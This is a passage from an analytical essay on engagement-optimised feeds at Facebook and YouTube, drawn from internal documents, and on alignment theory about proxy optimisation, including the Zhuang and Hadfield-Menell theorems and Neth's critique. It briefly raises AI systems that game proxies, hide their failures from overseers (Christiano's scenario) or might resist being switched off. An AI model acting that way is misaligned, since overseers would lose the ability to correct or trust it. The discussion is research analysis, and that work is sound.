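MSI mostly worked as a business measure. According to the Journal's documents, tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time spent declined. A 2019 note described by Metz also reports gains in interactions, daily users and revenue, but with people spending more time looking at their feeds. The two accounts may cover different periods or use different definitions of time spent. Users also benefited. One memo found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and more meaningful to users, than those from distant acquaintances.

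In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly, and many said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's large well-being survey that year, however, did not find that users' lives had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching users. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

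He had reasons to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers found something similar. A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true well beyond BuzzFeed. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story could easily produce both, but either way publishers learn to run more shocking stories.

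Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had adapted their posts to the new ranking. In an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works". These accounts fit adversarial Goodhart fairly closely, though they come from the parties themselves, which have an obvious interest in blaming Facebook for their attack adverts.

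The strongest internal evidence concerned reshares, which the new measure rewarded heavily. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". A component called "downstream MSI" made this worse by raising a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank higher in someone's feed because it was likely to start arguments among other people.

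The researchers' evidence concerns which posts the feed spread and what publishers did in response. It doesn't establish that MSI caused Europe's political divisions. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, which is compatible with all the researchers' findings.

### Fixes that Facebook adopted and refused

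In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Researchers later found in early tests that reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change to other topics. By then Facebook had also made changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to her memo about the meeting, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but did not think the company "could go broad" with it. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. Hagey and Horwitz report that he worried about people engaging less with Facebook.

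If that account is right, outside the protected topics and countries quality could decide between two rankings with about the same MSI, but could not justify a material loss of MSI. A manager who had heard about the harm made this choice at the April 2020 meeting, so "the algorithm is indifferent" describes that meeting poorly. It is a fair description of the MSI points, because the ranking software had no information about political harm except where engineers had added a model to predict it.

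Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes a one-month test to gather evidence for wider changes. Staff planned to try a speed limit on reshares, a demotion for deep reshares and the complete removal of downstream MSI, each on a different group, in most of the countries outside the United States that the company considered at highest risk. They would measure inflammatory content and misinformation, but also MSI and the number of sessions. They liked these fixes because none required judging what a post said. Facebook's classifiers missed a lot in many of those countries, and staff thought a general limit on virality would be easier to defend than decisions about individual posts. Facebook had already launched demotions for deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee commented that they had reduced inflammatory content there.

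Facebook reportedly refused fixes because they would reduce engagement. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin read another batch of the documents as showing that political fears also stopped some fixes. Facebook denied that it had built changes and then withheld them because of how they might affect any one party.

Some demotions also failed because the scores they reduced were too high. Facebook could halve a post's score when a classifier judged it harmful, and since the average post scored a few hundred, this usually pushed it far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, which was enough to rank first even when halved. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, an investigation for The Washington Post, Merrill and Oremus (2021) quote an employee's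 reaction, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said the company had concluded that the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics, a view much like the one staff had given Zuckerberg in April 2020.

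Facebook responded faster when MSI reduced its number of users. In April 2018 it found that MSI was lowering the number of people in India who used the site each day on Android phones. By the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it would mix MSI with more video. Part of the difference in speed must come from measurement, because a company can count daily users by the next morning but needs surveys, classifiers or complaints to detect that politics has become nastier. When a proxy is so much quicker to measure than the goal, it comes to dominate decisions even among people who care about the goal.

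### The angry reaction

One small example is the weight Facebook gave a single emoji, which Merrill and Oremus trace year by year. In 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, reasoning that a reaction took an extra step and so indicated a stronger impression. It also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Live video at one point counted for up to 600 times its normal weight, and according to an internal document, this made several low-quality videos spread very fast.

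A staff member warned early on that the weights might favour controversial posts, including ones that made people angry. A colleague replied that it was possible. Someone who clicks the angry face may mean "more people should know about this" or "I never want to see this again", but the formula counted either one as five likes. Zuckerberg once told a user that the angry face was a way to show dislike.

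| Date | Weight of the angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That year staff proposed giving less weight to the reactions that appeared most often on bad posts, but at the last minute the company decided not to do so worldwide. One employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types", which suggests that managers were uneasy about ranking emotions. Some colleagues had argued that anger was a core human emotion, and that posts that provoked it might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

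Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, then lowered the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Metz found that staff had considered 0.5 for the angry reaction and asked the communications department whether 0.5 or zero would be easier to defend publicly.

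After the cut to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. One document recorded no change in user activity. Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these effects were, and Facebook was adjusting other signals at about the same time, for example by no longer counting single-character comments.

The totals help explain why activity did not fall. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three. They mattered because they were concentrated on a small class of posts. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger when all five new reactions had the same weight. The objection is fair, since Facebook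 did not set out to promote anger. Its mistake was to give equal weight to reactions that meant different things, and to keep doing so after its researchers had pointed out the difference.

This and YouTube's tabloid videos are two cases where removing bad content did not reduce engagement. The trade-off Zuckerberg feared could still be real, because adopted fixes are a biased sample. Companies are more likely to adopt a fix when tests show that it barely reduces engagement, and the fixes that would have reduced it a lot probably never launched.

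### How the companies defend their measures

The companies say that they don't maximise engagement alone. In written answers to US senators, Bickert (2021) said that Facebook's teams also have goals for safety, security and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that the company would not call a team successful if it raised both engagement and problematic content. This appears to conflict with Stepanov's memo, but both accounts can be true if the company refuses changes that make content worse and also refuses improvements that reduce engagement, which would leave existing problems in place.

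Facebook also points to its surveys, which asked people whether a post was worth their time, as Lada and colleagues describe, and began asking them to list their closest friends. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains that the company looked for patterns in the answers, such as being in the same photos or checking in at the same places, and used them to predict whose posts each person wanted to see. This improves the guess about which friends matter to someone, but it doesn't distinguish a close friend's wedding announcement from another complaint about the local council.

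Another reply, which has some merit, is that unhappy users leave, so a company that looks past the current quarter has to keep them happy. Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention, and that people who come back to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. In an internal Facebook presentation from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", an employee answered "Probably". The presentation claimed that usage drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

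The same presentation describes a harm that would not show up in the number of users leaving. A good ranking hides posts from people whose interests you don't share, so adding them as friends has almost no downside. Adding someone then stops meaning "I care about you" and comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". People end up sharing with near-strangers, so they post fewer personal things. Other employees disagreed, and the idea seems hard to test. But if it is right, everybody can be a little worse off without anyone having a reason to leave, especially if their friends are all still there. Outside researchers have since tested the effect of leaving more directly, by paying people to stay off social media.

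The companies also argue that harmful content is bad for business. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, wrote that the company has a financial interest in reducing extreme or hateful content because advertisers don't want their brands next to it (quoted in The Independent). Goodrow makes the same point about borderline videos, which many advertisers avoid. Advertisers' objections give a platform a good reason to remove the worst material, but much less reason to worry about an evening spent in dull arguments or a video someone later regrets watching, because no advertiser objects to those.

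Clegg (2021), in *You and the Algorithm*, also rejected the idea that users are powerless victims of manipulation. In the full essay, which SmartCompany republished, he compares the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other decides what to cook. Users do choose their friends, and they can hide posts or sort the feed by newest first. But the comparison leaves out that the platform earns more when users stay longer.

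### What the companies say they optimise in 2025 and 2026

Companies now mention satisfaction more often when they describe their systems, but engagement is still prominent. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, says that the feed predicts what people will find "most valuable and relevant". Most of the predictions it lists are about actions, such as whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, look at who liked it, or follow a link and stay on the other site. The list also includes whether someone will click "Show more", a button for requesting similar posts. Meta describes these as some of the significant predictions and doesn't publish their weights, so outsiders can't calculate how much a survey answer or a comment counts today.

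Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for Reels, the company's short videos, that was trained on surveys shown to randomly chosen users in the feed. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports the survey question as "How well does this video match your interests?", answered on a five-point scale. Meta says that adding the model raised satisfaction, engagement and retention together. The survey is a real change from counting likes and seconds, and it should help with videos that people watch out of morbid curiosity. But the survey still measures how well a video matches someone's interests, so a person trying to stop gambling could truthfully give five out of five to a video about betting odds.

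YouTube describes its system in similar terms. Todd Beaupré, who works on its recommendations, said in remarks reported by Search Engine Journal in 2025 that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. An undated YouTube guide lists clicks, viewing time, likes and survey answers as signals, and also describes the demotion of borderline videos. Writing about the industry more generally in 2025, Moehring and colleagues said that some platforms still maximise predicted engagement and reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. If so, even when a ranking formula includes survey answers, usage counts for more in the decision to launch it. Lawsuits have since made public more internal research on how the companies made such decisions.

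## Alignment theory turns the argument into a theorem, 2014 to 2026

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for test scores makes teachers neglect whatever the tests don't measure. AI researchers have studied a similar problem in which an agent keeps raising the measured result until no further increase is possible.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, wrote in a 2014 discussion on Edge.org that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The machine needs only the ability to make high-quality decisions for this to happen, not consciousness or ill will. Neth quotes the comment as the intuition behind a later proof.

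Suppose a delivery firm tells a route planner to minimise travel time and nothing else. The planner will choose the highest speed the van can manage, because speed saves time and the objective does not include fuel use or the effect on cyclists. The objective gives no reason to repaint the van, since colour does not affect travel time. Russell needed the word "often" because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if pushing it there helps the objective.

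In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano imagined proxy optimisation across a whole society. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a machine can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why a choice would turn out well. Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported life satisfaction than to help them live good lives. Christiano argued that machine learning widens this gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for improving anything measurable.

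One of Christiano's examples is a police force that aims to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. In his scenario, people notice such problems for a while, improve the proxies and add restrictions. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them to machines that also optimise something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, especially since they really would be getting richer for a while. In the comments, Christiano added that developers could probably stop AI systems from openly killing people by training them to produce outcomes that look acceptable on video. He expected the videos to keep looking fine after things had gone badly wrong.

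*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this scenario is likely enough to worry about. The scenario depends on machine learning favouring easily measured goals much more strongly than people and their institutions already do. Police chiefs could suppress complaints long before computers existed, so AI would have to ease suppression faster than it eases honest policing. Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, replied to Christiano that such halfway worlds seem unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like Facebook's click-maximising, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose control almost entirely. Christiano's own median expectation at the time was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

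### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's "often" into a theorem with stated conditions. They describe the world by a list of numbers, $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$, which they call attributes. Each is something a person cares about, and more of it is always better. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes:

- A: advertising revenue, from clicks or watch time
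- B: the quality of engagement, such as meaningful interactions
- C: the diversity of the content
- D: the well-being of the community

True utility, $U(s)$, rises with every attribute. In the example it is simply A + B + C + D.

Resources are limited, so nobody can have as much as they like of everything. A cost function $c(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and a state of the world is feasible only if $c(s)\le 0$. For the recommender system the constraint is

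$$A^2+B^2+C^2+D^2\le 100$$

which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. The squares make each further unit of an attribute more expensive than the last. Every attribute *i* also has a floor $b_i$, below which it cannot fall.

The designers give the agent, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a robot, a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. In the example, revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The proxy is A + B, so the objective is indifferent to C and D, the unmentioned attributes.

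The robot then moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit. The robot can take any route that does this.

### Why unmentioned attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the world settles at some state $s^*$, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction, showing that if any of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could still increase the proxy.

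1. Suppose the world has settled at $s^*$ and an unmentioned attribute *k* is still above its floor, so that $s^*_k>b_k$.
2. Lower *k* by a small amount ε, without going below the floor. Cost rises with every attribute, so it must now fall: $c(s^*-\varepsilon e_k)<c(s^*)\le 0$, where $e_k$ means one unit of attribute *k*.
3. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on *k*.
4. Spend what this has freed on a mentioned attribute *j*. Since cost changes smoothly, without jumps, there is some small increase δ that the world can afford: $c(s^*-\varepsilon e_k+\delta e_j)\le 0$.
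5. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score. So $s^*$ did not maximise the proxy, and the robot would not have stopped there.

As long as the robot can still cut a feed's diversity, it can give the space to something that earns slightly more.

The proof does not use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that has no value in itself but tends to accompany something valuable. Engagement seems to be mostly a proxy of this kind. If people care only about *x* and a company maximises *y* because the two used to rise together, *x* ends at its lowest possible value.

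The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources. If happier users also clicked more, making them unhappy would free no resources for the robot to use elsewhere. YouTube found that demoting tabloid videos slightly raised total watch time. Perhaps YouTube had not yet reached the point where quality and watch time compete, in which case the theorem could still apply later. Or perhaps the two don't compete at all for this kind of video, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

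The theorem also doesn't specify how long any of this takes. Neth cites John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to hope that proxies won't fail until then.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot how their recommender system behaves as the robot optimises A + B. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Simple arithmetic gives the same shape, if we add the assumption that each attribute has a floor of 0. (Below 0 the squares would start growing again, so an attribute would cost more as it fell, which the model rules out.)

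Theorem 1 implies that C and D end at 0. That leaves A² + B² ≤ 100, so A + B is largest when both equal √50, or about 7.07. The robot therefore ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where true utility is 14.1. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

Whether 14.1 is an improvement depends on where the feed started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that it starts with newest-first or random ranking and high diversity and well-being. One such starting point, (4, 4, 5, 5), uses 82 of the 100 units of resources, so the robot can at first raise A and B without taking anything from C or D.

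| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Spare resources run out | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Trading | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Trading | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot could take a different route, perhaps cutting C and D earlier than necessary, but every route ends in the same place. On this route, most of the damage comes late. In the last step the proxy rises by 1% and true utility falls by 12%, because the robot gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being for a tiny gain in A and B. A person would stop long before that, but the robot continues because the proxy is still rising.

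With the same proxy and robot but a feed that starts at (2, 2, 3, 3), utility begins at 10. If the robot again uses up the spare resources first, it raises A and B to 6.4 each and utility to 18.8. It then trades away C and D, and utility falls to 14.1. This is the same final value as before, but it is now 4.1 higher than at the start.

Adding attributes to the proxy helps, but every incomplete proxy still ends in a loss from the starting utility of 18. With *J* of the four attributes in the proxy, the robot ends at a utility of 10√*J*, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two and 17.3 for three. By symmetry, choosing C and D, the attributes that sound most virtuous, leads to the same loss as choosing any other pair, because the robot then takes resources away from revenue and engagement quality.

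These totals include advertising revenue, which mainly benefits the company. If we count only B, C and D, the users' total falls to 7.1, from 14 with the better start and from 8 with the worse one. So even where overall utility improved, users were worse off, and the gain came from revenue rising from 2 to 7.1. Anyone who says that optimising engagement has worked should therefore specify whose utility they are counting.

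### When the loss has no limit

An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say themselves that Theorem 1 is unsurprising and that the end state may not even be suboptimal. Their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which optimisation must eventually do harm. It concerns the set of states that the world can afford and that people would rate at *u* or better, ignoring the floors:

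$$S_u=\{s: c(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

A set is compact if it includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. The theorem states that $S_u$ is compact for every *u* if and only if optimising a proxy eventually lowers true utility to any given level or below, provided that the floor of an attribute the proxy omits is low enough. This second condition must hold for every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions but omits at least one, and for every attribute it omits.

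The main part of the proof resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Because $S_u$, the set of states that people would rate at *u* or better, is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From there, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and raise a mentioned one, provided the floor allows it. This raises the proxy score, so the highest scores must belong to states that people would rate below *u*. The robot ends up in one of those states whichever algorithm it uses.

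Neth gives an example where compactness fails. Suppose $x+y\le 5$, true utility is $x+2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Swapping a unit of $x$ for a unit of $y$ always raises true utility by 1, so when the robot sacrifices $x$ completely, it does what a person with this utility function would want.

Compactness rules out such endless good bargains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when it holds by defining an attribute's "sensitivity", which is the extra utility it gives per unit of resources:

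$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial c/\partial s_i}$$

The condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns, meaning its sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. This result needs some technical assumptions. Utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the cost of increasing an attribute must never approach zero. Under these conditions, a system that keeps giving up sleep for more hours of video will eventually make a bad trade.

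### Neth's objections, and two better conditions

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't ensure that the floors are low enough for the theorem to guarantee a loss. The feed that began at (2, 2, 3, 3) had floors at 0, which kept its utility from falling below 14.1. Higher floors can also prevent a loss from the better start. If C and D could never fall below 4, the robot would end with A and B at 5.83 and a utility of 19.7, above the original 18.

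For a real feed, then, a lot depends on how much damage it can do. People can close the app and talk to their friends, and much of their well-being depends on things no feed controls. That may set a fairly high floor on well-being for most users and a much lower one for a few. The model can't be used to estimate these floors, because whoever uses it has to supply them.

Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some value, $S_u$ for that value includes every feasible state. Having less of everything is always feasible, so this set extends downwards without end and is not compact. Yet a proxy can surely fail in a world where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth demonstrates this by compressing an unbounded utility function into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how people rank the states.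 The robot does the same thing as before, but compactness no longer holds. It seems odd for a condition about harm to depend on such a change of scale.

He proposes two replacements. The weaker, Minimal Balance, requires that in any feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one attribute the proxy omits is above its floor. The four-attribute feed meets this condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Together with Theorem 1, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy cannot reach the best state, though the result may still be better than the starting point.

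Actual Balance requires that some attribute omitted from the proxy starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing.

The best feasible state with D at 0 has the other three attributes at 5.77 each and a utility of 17.3. That is less than the starting utility of 18 at (4, 4, 5, 5), so Actual Balance holds there and correctly predicts a loss. It is more than the starting utility of 10 at (2, 2, 3, 3), so the condition fails there for D and, by symmetry, for C, and the robot does raise the total.

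Actual Balance guarantees a loss where it holds, but losses can also occur where it fails. At (3.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5), utility is 16. The condition fails because the highest utility possible with one attribute at 0 is 17.3, yet optimising A + B still lowers utility to 14.1. The condition considers the loss of only one attribute, while the robot sacrifices both C and D. Comparing the starting utility with 14.1, the highest possible with both C and D at 0, correctly predicts the loss here.

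Neth defends Actual Balance by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that things are often the way they are for a reason. This is plausible for a person's life or a university department, but less obvious for a feed, because few people chose the newest-first timeline for its balance. Twitter users' mixed ratings of the two kinds of ranking suggest that a newest-first feed is a good starting point in some respects and a poor one in others.

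### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth notes that a proxy that includes every attribute can still go wrong if it gives them the wrong weights, a case the original model does not cover. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to such proxies and find conditions under which they can be catastrophic, meaning that the expected value to humans falls to the lowest possible level as optimisation grows without limit.

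An agent that controls two switches at a railway junction illustrates a simpler version. It can send two trains straight on, turn either one, or turn both, which makes them crash.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's proxy matches people's ratings for three of the four settings, but a powerful optimiser will still choose the crash because the proxy wrongly gives it the highest value. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about just one state can be catastrophic.

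This result concerns what testing could miss. It does not show that training tends to produce such an agent, and testing this one on all four settings would reveal the mistake at once. Testing quickly gets harder, though, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that sufficiently capable agents with fixed goals about outcomes will tend towards catastrophe.

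A proxy may also reward something that people want only as a step towards something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a very valuable goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can reach the goal again. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the goal's reward for staying in an intermediate state, the agent may earn more on average by never leaving that state. A hypothetical dating app might give a little credit for every day of lively messaging and a lot for a lasting relationship. Couples who find each other stop using the app, so the app may earn more credit from people who keep messaging. In that case, maximising the proxy would keep people single, even though the proxy leaves nothing out.

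### What each remedy needs to measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer remedies as well as proofs. All of the remedies need some information about the attributes the designers could not measure, though some need much less than others.

The simplest remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute the proxy doesn't mention. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the mentioned attributes as people do. From (4, 4, 5, 5) the robot could raise A and B only to 5, where utility is 20, which happens to be the maximum. From (2, 2, 3, 3) it would stop at 18.8. The designers wouldn't need to know how much diversity or well-being is worth, but the robot would have to detect when it was changing them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and nobody has written it down. Researchers have tried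 limiting the robot's overall effect on the world, but a feed limited in this way would also have trouble doing much good.

Another remedy is for people to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a wasteful robot might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before anyone could react. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from attributes outside the proxy only what it needs to raise those in it. They prove that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility.

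In the feed example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the scarcest attributes matter most. At (4, 4, 5, 5), A and B have a sensitivity of 0.125 and C and D have 0.1, so A + B is the right proxy at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal. By the time A and B reach 6, their sensitivity has fallen to 0.083 and that of C and D has risen to 0.134, so the designers should already have changed the proxy to C + D.

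YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time and then to surveys look like an informal version of this. But the guarantee also requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Facebook took three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, and all the while its software ranked posts for everyone who opened the app.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's most ambitious proposal combines these two remedies. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. In their model, this eventually reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that it requires people to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to true utility at every stage, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The objection seems right as a criticism of the guarantee, though Neth accepts that changing proxies over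 time sometimes helps.

Neth calculates the value of better measurement by subtracting the final utility under the proxy from the best possible utility. In the feed example this is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, so finding and maximising true utility would be worthwhile if doing so used up no more than 5.9 units of utility.

His preferred approach, which he calls "chill optimization", is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things get worse. People then try to build a better proxy and begin again. They only need to know whether things are improving, so they don't have to measure each attribute or even know how good things are. The approach may not reach the best state, and it may not help at all if utility falls from the beginning.

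The feed example gives this approach some support. Just past the best state, true utility falls very slowly. When A and B go from 5 to 5.5, the proxy rises by 10% and utility drops by only 0.6%, which a survey would almost certainly miss. Missing it does little harm, because a survey that could detect only falls of 5% or more would still stop the robot at a utility of 19, well above the 14.1 it would otherwise reach.

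That calculation assumes that the harm shows up immediately and that nothing else is affecting people's lives. Neth points out that the effects may come late, and that utility may fall because of a natural disaster or an adversary while the optimisation is helping. Platforms face both problems. Ranking changes typically affect well-being too little for an ordinary experiment to detect within six months, and during those months users also change jobs, fall ill and live through elections. A company can isolate its feed's effect by comparing randomly chosen groups, but only if it keeps the groups separate for long enough and surveys enough people.

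Stopping also requires someone willing and able to stop. Companies may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on, and an advanced AI system might resist being switched off. Neth nevertheless thinks that ensuring people can switch AI systems off is more tractable than finding the perfect proxy for every situation.

Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit the pressure from the start. One is the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the highest-scoring 10% of actions instead of always taking the top one. The railway junction has only four settings, so the top 10% would still be the crash. Among thousands of settings, a few disastrous ones with mistakenly high scores would make up a small share of the top 10%, so the agent would usually avoid them. Here too, choosing the percentage takes some knowledge of how common such errors are.

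## Models of when engagement and welfare part, 2019 to 2026

The theorem on unmentioned attributes assumes that engagement and welfare compete for the same resources, but it doesn't explain why they would. Several later models supply a cause. People may act on impulse, only a few users may have strong tastes, creators may adapt to the ranking, or the system may change what its users want.

### A platform that wants its users to be happy

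*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make users happy. The platform can observe only what users do, so it treats longer sessions as a sign that they are happier. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

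In the model, a user looks at items one at a time, and two parts of her mind decide whether she goes on. Impulse reacts to the item she has just seen, while her considered judgement looks ahead. Four numbers matter:

- *v*: the average value of an item to her considered judgement, as long as she still wants more
- *W*: the value of what she would otherwise be doing in that time
- *q*: the chance, after each item, that she still wants more
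- *p*: the chance that an item sets off the impulse to see another, whether or not she wants more

While she still wants more, each item gives her *v* − *W* on balance, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These are worth nothing to her and each costs her *W*. (If the last item she wanted doesn't set off the impulse, she leaves at once.) So

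$$\text{net utility}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \text{session length}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose that *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. She wants five items on average, and each is worth 0.5 more than her alternative.

| *p* | Items per visit | Net utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

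If a platform kept raising *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", sessions would grow by half and then the user would quit. They prove that when only *p* varies, the longest sessions leave the user with zero utility. This fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

The platform could also have reached 7.5 items by holding her interest for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 13/15, the average session is again 7.5 items, but her utility is 3.75. Average session length is therefore the same for this feed as for the one that leaves her with nothing.

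The model favours platforms by assuming that the user can predict the average value of a visit and stays away if it is negative. A platform can therefore waste all the value of her visits, but it can't leave her worse off than if she had never come. But a user who believed that *p* was 0.5 when it was 0.75 would keep coming back and lose 0.5 each time. The model also works against platforms, because it counts only the considered judgement as what the person really wants. Some people would say that an unplanned hour of silly videos was a good hour.

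### When longer sessions are a good sign

More moreish items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that every 0.1 added to *p* also adds 0.08 to *v*. Utility then rises from 2.5 at *p* = 0 to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero near *p* = 0.86, where sessions average 10.9 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only up to *p* = 0.5. This pattern is overoptimisation, which Baker's model of a distorted measure could not produce by itself.

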